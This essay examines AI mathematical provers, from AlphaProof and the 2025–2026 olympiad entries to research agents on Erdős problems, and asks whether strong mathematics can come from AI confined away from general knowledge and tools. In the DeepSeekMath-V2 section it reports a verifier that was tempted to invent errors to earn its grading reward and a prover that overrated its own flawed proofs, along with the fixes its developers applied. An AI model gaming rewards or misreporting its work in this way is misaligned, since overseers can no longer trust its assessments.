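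### Where people and general models came in

AlphaProof drew on human work and general language models at seven points, some in building the prover and others in running it on a contest problem.

| What entered | Who or what supplied it | Used to build it? | Used to run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens of mathematics and code | Human authors, mostly | Yes | No new text, but the network keeps what it learned |
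| Mathlib | Lean's community | Yes, as examples of proofs | Yes, as the library that new proofs cite |
| About a million problems in ordinary language | People | Yes | No |
| Lean versions of those problems | A fine-tuned Gemini model | Yes | No |
| Lean versions of the contest problems | People | No | Yes |
| Candidate answers | Gemini 1.5 Pro with Python and handwritten examples | No | Yes, when a problem asked for an answer |
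| Variants of a hard problem | A language model | No | Yes, during test-time training |

The fourth row shows that a general model can make a prover's training data without being part of the prover. Once the 80 million statements existed, AlphaProof would have worked just as well without the translator. A new prover can also be trained without its own translator. Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof on 96,967 translated statements from a public collection, without running a translation model themselves.

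The last two rows differ from the others because they cover the olympiad itself, where a general model supplied candidate answers and a language model wrote problem variants for AlphaProof's test-time training. The system that scored 28 points therefore included more than the prover, and parts of it had been trained on far more than mathematics. "AlphaProof" can refer to the 3-billion-parameter network with its search or to the whole system, so a claim that AlphaProof is confined to mathematics may be true of only one of them.

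AlphaProof doesn't need a general language model running if the user supplies a theorem already stated in Lean. The Putnam problems in the supplement are stated this way. One of them already gives the value of an integral as 3π/8, so AlphaProof only has to prove that the value is correct. A mathematician with a precise conjecture could use AlphaProof in the same way.

### A bounded prover or a product of general AI

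AlphaProof can be read as evidence for mathematics-only AI. At run time, its core prover takes Lean goals as input and outputs tactics, without sending messages or opening files. The prover's network is small, and its training excluded the general web. Gemini contributed no proof steps, so the proving ability came from attempts that Lean had checked.

Translating a problem into Lean also removes most of its information about the world. A question about the price of apples becomes an equation between numbers. A variable may still be called `price`, but the shop, the customer and the reason for buying apples are gone. Gemini was trained on text about all of these, but very little of that knowledge could reach AlphaProof through the Lean statements.

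AlphaProof's use of computing supports the opposite reading. Kripner and Straka report that it used 100,000 TPU-days to translate problems and 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind thus used more computing to have a general model write exercises than to train the prover to solve them. It probably would not have done so if AlphaProof could have learned as well from Mathlib alone.

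The people who posed the million problems contributed to AlphaProof's training by choosing questions that have neat answers and reward a good idea. Hobson's prover was supposed to practise on random grammatical statements, and AlphaProof provides no evidence that this would work. Its success supports a weaker proposal, in which the prover learns from human problems but not from most human prose.

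AlphaProof is a poor example if the aim of restricting AI to mathematics is to avoid building general AI, since a general model had to exist before its training could begin. This dependence may be acceptable if the aim is to get strong mathematics out of a system that people need not fear. The general models that did the translation in 2024 were much weaker than today's, and a developer could inspect or filter the translated statements before training on them. A future prover might not need a more dangerous translator than AlphaProof had.

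The text used in pretraining is harder to separate. Deleting Gemini afterwards would not remove whatever the network learned from 300 billion tokens of human writing. AlphaProof probably contains little information about people compared with a general model, but this is a guess based on its training data, and its olympiad scores don't measure it.

I think the bounded reading is right about the core prover while it runs, and the dependent reading is right about how it was developed. It is harder to tell whether developing it required general language models or whether they were merely convenient.

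### Taking the general model away

To find out, researchers could train several copies of one prover with the same network, the same number of practice statements and the same computing budget for reinforcement learning. Only the source of the statements would differ:

- a general language model that translates human problems
- a translator trained only on mathematical text and Lean
- a program that alters Mathlib's theorems by fixed rules, for example by dropping a condition or replacing a number
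- people who write the Lean statements by hand

All the provers would then attempt new olympiad problems that people had translated and supplied with answers. None of the provers would train on variants of these problems. If the prover with the mathematical translator did as well as the one with the general model, the general model was convenient but not necessary. If it did much worse, the next step would be to check whether the mathematical translator's output was poor or just too repetitive. The copy trained on altered theorems would test whether a prover needs human problems at all.

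Handwritten statements would probably run out first, since nobody has millions of them. The researchers would have to compare equally small collections to measure quality, then compare as many statements as each source can supply to see how much a general model gains from being able to produce more.

The role of general models at run time needs a different test. Researchers would let one trained prover practise on variants from a language model, then repeat the run with variants from a list of fixed edits. Several of Kohli's examples look easy to produce mechanically, since restricting a theorem to even numbers or limiting the size of a number only requires adding a hypothesis in Lean. If both runs used the same amount of computing, any difference in results would show what the language model's broader knowledge contributed. A third run, in which the prover spent the same computing on search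 alone, would show whether practising on variants works better than searching longer.

The effect of the pretraining text is worth testing separately. Researchers could pretrain one network on mathematics and code, as was done for AlphaProof, and another on formal libraries only. If the second matched the first after enough reinforcement learning, developers could remove nearly all the prose from the prover's training data.

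These experiments would take an enormous amount of computing at AlphaProof's scale. NanoProof makes smaller versions possible, because Kripner and Straka released its data, code and trained network. Its reinforcement learning took 45 hours on four accelerator cards, and the whole project used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. The prover solved 50.8% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition and undergraduate problems, when given 16 attempts at each. But it can't yet solve olympiad problems at AlphaProof's level, so a result from it might not hold for a stronger prover. For example, general translations could be indispensable for hard problems even if they made no difference on easy exercises.

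## The 2025 gold medals and the turn to general models

In 2024, Google DeepMind used its general model, Gemini, mainly to write exercises for a specialised prover. A year later, a version of Gemini solved five of the six olympiad problems itself, in ordinary prose and within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI reported the same score from an experimental general model. Harmonic and ByteDance also solved five, using specialised systems that write proofs in Lean. Those systems also relied on large language models, so their matching score is weaker evidence than it may seem of what an AI that has learned only mathematics can do.

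### Four systems and the same five problems

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes Google's entry. The three researchers behind OpenAI's entry discussed it in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast episode from the investment firm Sequoia Capital. The start-up Harmonic and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, published technical reports named after their systems, *Aristotle* (2025) and *Seed-Prover* (2025).

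| | OpenAI's experimental model | Gemini Deep Think | Aristotle | Seed-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 5 problems, 35 points | 5 problems, 35 points | 5 problems | 4 problems by the deadline, a fifth later |
| Time | 4.5 hours per paper | 4.5 hours per paper | Harmonic announced the result on 28 July | Days for the harder problems; deadline 18 July |
| Tools | Prose, no Lean | Prose, no Lean | Lean and a geometry engine | Lean and a geometry engine |
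| Who or what checked the proofs | Former medallists hired by OpenAI | IMO coordinators | Lean and the geometry engine | Lean and the geometry engine |
| Starting point | A general reasoning model | Gemini, with extra training on proofs | A pretrained language model with over 200 billion parameters | A large language model; for geometry, one pretrained on code and mathematics |

The scores are nearly identical but were obtained under different conditions. IMO coordinators marked Gemini's proofs by the same criteria as the contestants', but they confirmed only the answers, not the system that produced them. Three former medallists marked each of OpenAI's proofs, and all three agreed. The company also published the proofs for others to check. People first translated the problems by hand for the two Lean systems, as they had for AlphaProof.

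ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved four problems by the deadline, worth 28 points, which was seven short of the 2025 gold cutoff. It finished Problem 1 after the deadline. Harmonic's report credits Seed-Prover with a gold-level score, apparently counting the late proof.

None of the four solved Problem 6, which was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. If the gaps run along the diagonal, the rest of the grid takes 4,048 tiles. The minimum is 2,112, and the arrangement that achieves it is much harder to find. On a 4 × 4 grid, the diagonal arrangement takes six tiles, but five are enough if the four gaps surround a 2 × 2 tile in the middle.

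OpenAI's model used a lot of computing on Problem 6 and then output "no answer". Alex Wei, who led the work, told Sequoia Capital that hard combinatorics problems often need a leap of insight, while the models are better at problems that break into many small steps. AlphaProof had also been weak at combinatorics, possibly because such problems are awkward to write in Lean. The systems that wrote proofs in prose did not need Lean and still failed, so Lean is probably not the whole explanation, though this is only one problem.

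### Lean provers that draft in prose

Aristotle combines informal reasoning with Lean in a loop. A language model writes a proof in prose, breaks it into short lemmas (intermediate claims) and translates each lemma's statement into Lean. The model corrects any errors Lean reports in the translations. A search program similar to AlphaProof's then tries to prove the lemmas and the main theorem. If the theorem is still unproved, the model receives a list showing which lemmas were proved and writes new ones.

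Aristotle can produce a correct formal proof from a flawed informal draft. Problem 4 concerns sequences in which each number depends on the divisors of the previous one. One of Aristotle's drafts found a case in which the next term is smaller, then concluded that the sequence would be strictly decreasing and must eventually become constant, which is impossible for a strictly decreasing sequence. The draft conflated three meanings of "decreasing", an error that a tired human grader might miss. When Aristotle turned the argument into Lean, it kept the main idea and filled the gap.

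Aristotle also writes prose during the search, as comments alongside its Lean commands. Harmonic had to require these comments early in training, but later the reward for finished proofs was enough to keep the model writing them. Harmonic takes this as confirmation that informal reasoning helps the formal search. Testing the model without the comments would provide stronger evidence.

Seed-Prover writes a whole Lean proof at once, starting with lemmas, and then revises it using Lean's error messages. For one problem from the 2022 olympiad, it needed 8,192 attempts to find a proof without revision, but only the equivalent of 64–256 single attempts with revision.

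For the hardest problems, Seed-Prover begins with about 5,000 conjectures. If a problem concerns an unknown function, one conjecture might be that the function always increases, and another that it never takes the same value twice. Seed-Prover tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, stores those it proves and uses them to suggest more. After several days it may have thousands of proved facts, from which it selects a few hundred to help with the final proof. Problems 1, 3 and 4 needed this method. The exploration takes place in Lean, but it relies on a model that can propose properties worth trying.

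Like AlphaProof, both systems relied on a language model to propose answers to problems that asked for one. Problem 3, for example, asks for the smallest constant that bounds a certain family of functions, and the answer is 4. ByteDance used Seed1.6-Thinking, one of its reasoning models, for this step.

These systems are specialised in that they accept only machine-checked proofs, but not in what they have learned. Aristotle's model is nearly 70 times the size of AlphaProof's network. Harmonic doesn't name the model it started from, but a pretrained language model that large has almost certainly learned from much more than mathematics. ByteDance is also vague about the origin of its main prover, though the prover's training prompts included hints and proofs in ordinary language.

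The leading open Lean provers of mid-2025 were more clearly based on general models. Kimina-Prover and Goedel-Prover-V2 started from Alibaba's Qwen models, and the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 started from DeepSeek's general model V3. None of these systems tests what a prover trained without general text could do.

Geometry is again an exception. ByteDance's geometry program, whose language model had already been trained on code and mathematics, solved 43 of 50 past olympiad problems, while AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the same 50. The programs differ in other ways, but the small gap fits the earlier finding that pretraining adds little when a symbolic engine does the deduction.

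### Rewarding a proof without a formal checker

OpenAI and Google avoided Lean. Their published explanations describe three main methods: longer reasoning, parallel attempts, and reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check. According to Sequoia Capital, models' reasoning time had risen from about a tenth of a minute to about a hundred minutes within roughly a year. Google's model explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering. OpenAI also ran several agents in parallel.

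Training was the harder problem. Developers had already improved language models by rewarding final answers that a program can easily check, such as the answer 4 in Problem 3. But contestants earn most of the points on that problem for proving that 4 always works and that no smaller number does. A model might find 4 just by trying small cases, and a reward based only on the answer would score a correct guess as highly as a rigorous proof.

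Neither company explains how its system judged proofs during training. OpenAI's researchers said they couldn't go into detail about their parallel methods, and said of the reward only that they had made progress on hard-to-verify tasks. Google refers to "novel reinforcement learning techniques" and extra data on theorem proving. It also gave Gemini a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems. Its announcement doesn't give the collection's size, the number of parallel attempts or the amount of computing used.

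The two companies also mean slightly different things by generality. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI said of her team's methods that "there's nothing that's very bespoke to IMO here." Google claims that Gemini "operated end-to-end in natural language", which could be true even if Google had prepared it specially for mathematics. Both models were still far more general than a Lean prover. Two months later, a version of Gemini Deep Think reached gold level in a programming contest (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*).

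OpenAI chose this route mainly because it could apply to more than one task, not because specialised systems had failed. Wei and his colleague Noam Brown had both worked on a system for the board game Diplomacy, and Brown had also worked on poker. Brown said these projects had taken years and that building another system for one task no longer seemed the best use of time. Wei added that informal reasoning applies to much more of the world than Lean does.

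When the podcast's host asked whether informal methods with enough computing could now match or surpass formal verification, Brown, who had just won with a general model, said that this was the wrong conclusion. He said that narrow AI can far surpass general AI in some domains, and that a general model might work best alongside a narrow system for formal mathematics.

### A model that grades its own proofs

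*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller public account of how to train on prose proofs. The researchers started from a general DeepSeek model and collected 17,503 competition problems. Mathematicians graded a sample of the model's attempted proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Shao and colleagues then trained a verifier, a language model that lists a proof's errors and predicts its grade.

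A verifier rewarded for predicting the right grade can earn that reward by giving a bad proof 0, even if the errors it lists don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the listed errors were real and justified the grade. Adding this check to the reward raised the average quality score of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its grades less accurate.

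They then used the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. This model also had a weakness. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. To discourage this, Shao and colleagues made the reward depend on both the proof and the self-assessment. If s is the verifier's grade, s′ is the grade the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its written analysis, the reward for a properly formatted response is

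0.76s + 0.24m(1 − |s′ − s|).

With a perfectly accurate analysis, m = 1, the rewards work out as follows.

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that can't find a proof therefore gets a higher reward for marking its attempt as a failure than for marking it as a success. It gets the highest reward if it finds and fixes its errors before it finishes. As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples, so Shao and colleagues generated many analyses of each new proof and had models check the reported errors. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely.

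For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 candidate proofs and 64 analyses of each. It revises the best candidates for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 of its analyses. The trained model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts assessed the final proofs, but the IMO did not. The olympiad problems had also been public for four months.

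This shows that a developer can reach about gold level without a formal checker, but not that OpenAI or Google used the same method. Passing 64 checks is also weaker evidence of correctness than acceptance by a kernel, because the same model does every check and may miss the same error each time.

### The 2026 scores and who graded them

The 2026 olympiad allowed a direct comparison between model graders and official ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron entered officially, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the IMO's graders gave it 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. It received full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Two separate evaluations by models had given its proofs for Problems 3 and 6 more credit than the official graders. The system settled on its four complete proofs within 76 minutes, so most of its score did not require longer reasoning.

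Several other systems reportedly did better, under very different kinds of grading.

| System | Reported score | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO graders, according to press reports |
| Xiaohongshu's dots.note-3.0 | 42 | IMO graders, according to the company |
| Nemotron | 30 | IMO graders |
| Claude Fable 5, in AutoFyn's test | All six problems | Another AI model, with three former medallists reviewing its work |
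| Four systems tested by Deedy Das | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |

Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved the perfect score of 42. Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote, says in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score under official judging. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026) cites Xiaohongshu as saying the rules forbade human intervention.

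Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, ran a separate test of systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that much of the press treated his results as equivalent to the two officially graded ones. In one case, Anthropic's model Claude graded work by Anthropic's own system. Given what happened with Nemotron, a perfect score from model graders is weak evidence of six correct proofs, though the score may well be right.

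AutoFyn's results have better support, but they come from its developers. AutoFyn is software that runs a language model through repeated attempts. The grading was stricter than the IMO's in one respect, since an incomplete proof earned nothing. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gives the model GLM 5.2 an average of 20.7 points in its provider's coding agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. Since the model was the same in both, a medal comparison between two models may largely reflect the software around them.

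Lean remained in use for olympiad problems. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that pairs informal reasoning with formal proofs in Lean. The system rejects a solution if the Lean proof leaves out part of the informal argument, even if Lean accepts the proof. Its developers had OpenAI's Codex and one former medallist do the grading.

### Does mathematical training spread to other abilities?

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that training a general model only on mathematics in its final stage could make it broader, even if the developer meant to make it narrower.

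The researchers first compared more than 20 public models that other developers had tuned for reasoning. Some had improved at mathematics without improving much at anything else, and the training method predicted this better than the model's size or design did. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at ordinary language tasks.

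These models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one general model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate solutions from a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
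|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| After imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The other reasoning tests cover science, programming, planning and medicine, and the language tasks include conversation and following instructions. The published average for reinforcement learning on the other reasoning tests is 60.0, but the four individual scores average 51.0.

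Even the corrected figure needs care, because about two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning comes from the planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitation model improved just as much on that test, probably because the original model often failed to answer in the required form and any training on questions and answers would have helped. The gains on science questions (from 42.6 to 57.7) and programming (from 29.7 to 40.6) are stronger evidence that reasoning ability carried over.

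Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal workings less than imitation did, which may be why it preserved the model's other abilities. This makes confinement harder, because a developer who starts with a general model and rewards it only for mathematics can't assume that its other abilities will fade, and some may improve. Imitation lowered scores on language tasks but raised them on planning, so it didn't produce the narrowness that a safety argument needs either.

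The experiment provides much less evidence about a system trained on mathematics from the start. Qwen had already learned about science, programming and people, so practising mathematics may only have helped it use that information, which AlphaGeometry did not have. To find out whether mathematical reasoning transfers to other subjects without such prior knowledge, researchers would have to train a model only on mathematics, then teach it a little of another subject and see whether it learned faster than an untrained model.

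### A quicker route

Google's results show most clearly how quickly general models advanced. Its specialised systems needed experts to translate the problems and took days of computing. Within a year, a general model scored higher without that translation or days of computing. The problems were different and Google did not say how much computing either entry used, but for a company that already had Gemini, the general approach was faster and needed less human help.

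OpenAI's core team of three people made its final push in about two months, but it relied on general models that many colleagues had built and trained. The comparison with mathematics-only systems would be very different for a laboratory starting from nothing. By 2025, most developers of provers could start with a general model that somebody else had already paid for, so they had little reason to find out how far they could get without one.

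No mathematics-only system with comparable computing power competed in 2025 and fell short of the general models. Nobody has shown that AlphaProof's approach, which used a small network, had reached its limit. Google said in 2025 that it was still developing AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry.

Formal systems still have an advantage over general models because a computer can check their proofs. Brown, who studied mathematics at university, said that he was not able to grade the proofs from OpenAI's model. Harmonic argues that checking a complicated prose proof can be almost as hard as writing one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that in January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle formalised them in Lean. Some of the problems turned out to have known solutions, but the two systems divided the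 work as Brown had suggested. Under this arrangement, narrow systems remain useful for helping to check proofs, while general models use their broader knowledge to do the mathematics.

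## Whether finding proofs requires an agent

By 2026, general models were proving new theorems, usually as research agents that software ran in a loop with tools. According to Aarhus University, the strongest systems for research mathematics are typically such agents, whether they write proofs in Lean or in prose. That fits Gwern's prediction that agents would win, but it doesn't show that the agents needed all their tools, since developers also add tools that are easy to add or save time. If a prover can do the same work without a network connection, someone who wants to confine it loses very little by disconnecting it.

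### Acting in Lean and acting in the world

In reinforcement learning, an agent is any system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and adjusts them to what it observes. AlphaProof is an agent in this sense because it chooses tactics and adjusts to the proof goals or errors that Lean returns. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) also calls it an agent.

In most discussions of AI risk, "agent" means a system that acts on files, networks or people. AlphaProof is not an agent in that sense, because it changes nothing outside the proof assistant. If `use s` fails in the proof about even numbers, it tries `use s + t`. By contrast, a research agent stuck on a lemma might download a paper or write a program to look for counterexamples.

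Some cases fall in between. For example, a model with a command line in a sealed container can run any program and delete its own files, but it can't send anyone a message.

Olympiad problems don't require a system that can act on anything beyond its own text. The general models that reached gold level in 2025 reportedly worked without tools. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry let Gemini run short Python programs to guess answers, and the 2025 models scored higher without that help.

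It's less clear how much a prover gains from step-by-step feedback. In December 2024, *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* reported that no systematic comparison was known between searching for a proof one step at a time and writing it out whole. Seed-Prover's results on one olympiad problem suggest that a prover can find a proof without Lean's error messages, but needs much less computation with them.

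### Four designs of AlphaProof Nexus

Open problems are a harder test because nobody knows in advance that a short solution exists. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AlphaProof Nexus on hundreds of open problems. AlphaProof Nexus is Google DeepMind's software for running general models together with Lean. According to a Chinese news report (张, 2026, *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*), *Science* published the work in October 2026.

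Nexus starts from a Lean file that states a theorem and has the command `sorry` in place of the proof. `sorry` closes any goal without proving it, so a program can write the outline of a proof and fill in the details later. An outline for the theorem about even numbers might look like this.

```
theorem even_plus_even (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
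  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  have key : m + n = s + t + (s + t) := by sorry
  exact ⟨s + t, key⟩
```

Lean confirms that the last line finishes the proof if `key` is true. The program still has to replace `sorry` with a proof of `key`.

In the simplest design, a sub-agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the outline with a search-and-replace command. Lean compiles the result and returns any error messages to Gemini. If gaps remain when the session ends, the sub-agent adds a comment on what it has learned and starts another session from there. Several sub-agents can work at once without sharing anything, and all stop when one finds a proof.

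The other designs add AlphaProof, a shared collection of outlines, or both. AlphaProof tries to fill a gap and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The software improves the outlines by a kind of artificial evolution.

| Design | Language model with Lean's error messages | AlphaProof | Shared outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes |
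| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To share outlines usefully, the software has to decide which unfinished proof deserves more work, and Lean can't help because it only determines whether a proof is complete. Designs C and D therefore have a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank outlines in groups of seven for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The software turns these rankings into ratings, much like those of chess players, and picks the outline with the highest value of

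q + 0.2√V / (v + 1).

Here q is the outline's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the software has already picked it, and V is the total number of picks. Suppose V is 100. An outline rated 0.9 that has been picked nine times scores 0.9 + 2/10 = 1.1. One rated 0.6 that has been picked once scores 0.6 + 2/2 = 1.6, so the software picks it next. The formula keeps the search from working only on an outline that rated well early on.

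### What Nexus solved

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran design D on all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement at the time. It solved nine (2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting the 344 unsolved problems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* compares this with Tao's estimate that AI succeeds on one or two per cent of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones.

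Problem 125 gives an idea of the difficulty. Let A be the set of whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, ...), and let B be the same for base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, ...). The problem is to determine how thin the set of sums a + b can get, with a in A and b in B.

Small cases are misleading, because every whole number up to 61 is such a sum, but 62 and 63 are not. Below 64, the largest member of A is 40 and the largest member of B is 21, which add up to 61, and the next members are 81 and 64. A similar gap appears whenever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. If both are near X, the smaller members of A reach only about X/2 and those of B about X/3, so no sums fall between about 5X/6 and X. The proof by design D uses scales at which the powers nearly coincide to thin out the set repeatedly, which shows that the sums have lower density zero. This means there are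 arbitrarily large N for which the sums make up as small a share as one likes of the numbers up to N.

In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate, AlphaProof could not prove the main lemma as a whole. Gemini then broke it into smaller claims, one about nearby powers and another about the gaps, and AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

Design D also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, and settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years. Another success depended on computation outside Lean. The mathematician Ben Green had asked whether two families of functions are the same. The agent handled a version with real numbers but not the version Green intended, which uses complex numbers. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample, the researchers stated it in Lean, and the agent proved that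 it works.

### The simplest design solved the same nine

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the other designs on the nine Erdős problems that design D had solved. Design A, which used neither AlphaProof nor shared outlines, solved all nine.

They compared the designs by cost. For designs A and B, they ran 100 independent attempts at each problem, then grouped the attempts to simulate teams of up to ten sub-agents. A team succeeds if any member does, so if each sub-agent has a 20% chance of success, a team of ten has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The cost of a success includes what every member spent until the first one succeeded.

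Design D was two to five times cheaper than the simpler designs on Problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient on the other four problems in the main comparison. Adding AlphaProof alone made a clear difference on only two of the six problems. These costs exclude AlphaProof's own computing, about $60 per problem, but including it would not change the overall result.

Changing the language model mattered much more. The simplest design solved none of the nine problems with the smaller models Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. AlphaProof by itself also solved none, but this comparison is a little unfair. The researchers ran it only as a search with a fixed network, without training it on variants of each problem, the compute-intensive method that had produced its best olympiad results.

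The comparison used only nine problems, all known successes for design D, so design A did well on a set that favoured design D. But nobody ran design A on the other 344 problems, where it might have solved a few that design D missed. The comparison shows that AlphaProof and the evolutionary search were unnecessary for these nine problems, but not whether the loop was necessary, because it didn't include a version of Gemini without Lean's error messages.

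The most important detail for confinement is how little design A can do. It edits parts of one Lean file and reads the compiler's response. It cannot search the literature, run experiments in Python or ask anyone for help. The file can still be harmful because Lean can run code while compiling it, so Tsoukalas and colleagues compile inside isolated containers. Within these limits, design A solved problems that had been open for decades. The limits applied only while it was running, and Gemini had already been trained on a great deal of mathematical literature and much else.

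Tsoukalas and colleagues had not expected this. When they planned the project, simple loops did poorly on competition problems, so they chose the elaborate design. They credit the change to better language models and to the compiler's feedback, and they expect design D's remaining advantage on the hardest problems to shrink.

### Literature and sub-agents on the OEIS conjectures

Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, gave the same 492 integer-sequence conjectures to newer models in a simple loop. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them at an average cost of about $10 each, while Nexus resolved 44. The Nexus team told Adamczewski that its own cost was similar.

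The higher score doesn't prove that simple loops are better, because the gap may mostly reflect the newer model. Nexus used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out about three months before Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the 147 successes may also be proofs of faulty statements, since Adamczewski took the formal statements as they were, whereas people reviewed those behind Nexus's 44 successes.

Adamczewski's other comparisons are more useful here because they keep the model the same. In one, the model could search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. In another, it could delegate to sub-agents and keep notes in a persistent memory. Neither affected the score on a random sample of 100 conjectures. With a sample that small and a success rate around 40%, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

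The conjectures are also a poor test of whether reading the literature helps a model find proofs. Most are elementary statements that have probably had little attention, and for 47% of them the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references, so a model may find little to read about them. The result might be different for questions with a long history.

In a sample of Erdős problems that Nexus's design D failed to solve, its best outlines often relied on lemmas that were presented as known results but did not exist. Access to the literature could have exposed these errors, though it would not have supplied a proof.

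All of Adamczewski's agents had a command line, Python and a computer algebra system, but no network connection. This shows that general models can resolve open conjectures without network access. Because every agent in the study had the command line, how much numerical experiments contributed is still unknown.

### Prose agents and the zeta function

Lean's feedback isn't always necessary in research. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent from February 2026, writes its arguments in ordinary prose, and its developers tried it on the ten questions of *First Proof*. Tsoukalas and colleagues cite it among the systems that have succeeded at research-level tasks, but they note that experts have to check such proofs carefully. Aletheia's successes alone can't show how much its agent software contributed. Measuring that would require running the same Gemini model on the same questions without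 the software, but with as much computing.

In a much longer run at Anthropic, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the zeros of the zeta function that matter for the primes lie on one line. Claude did not prove it, but showed that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous best of 41.6%. The result was announced in August 2026.

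The work took two sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running Claude as an agent, and 31 million tokens of output. Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed one another's arguments. The person's later messages were mostly encouragement.

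Anthropic reports no controlled test of whether any of this was necessary. The failure of the first attempt is only weak evidence that the sub-agents helped, because the second attempt also went much deeper and followed new encouragement. Luck may also have contributed.

The proof combines two lines of published research. It builds a quadratic form in which zeros on the line contribute positive directions and zeros off the line negative ones, then bounds the form's rank from two averages. By the simplest inequality of this type, at least (Σλ)²/Σλ² of a form's eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are non-zero. For example, if the eigenvalues add to 4 and their squares to 10, at least two must be non-zero, because 16/10 is more than 1. An argument like this needs no experiment or outside information once somebody knows which results to combine, though the numerical checks may have kept Claude from pursuing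 many false leads.

The internet access that Anthropic mentions served mainly to check the result. The sub-agents downloaded 54 papers to find out whether anybody had already published it. A person could do that job for a confined prover. It's harder to know whether Claude would have found the right combination if its training had not included those lines of research, which a prover trained only on formal mathematics would not have seen.

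Sometimes people do the work that agent software would otherwise do. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, lists Emiel Lorist and Felix Schwenninger's solution to Crouzeix's conjecture, a well-known question about matrices. They credit GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with exploring strategies and suggesting a useful lead, and say that they developed, checked and wrote the proof themselves.

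Single successes like these are hard to interpret, even when the developers describe the run in detail. Adamczewski points out that such announcements usually omit how many other problems the AI attempted, and that it is often unclear how much people guided it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

The largest of these projects is a formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a version that Lean accepts. Anthropic says the agents used a general-purpose model and produced about six billion tokens over 11 days.

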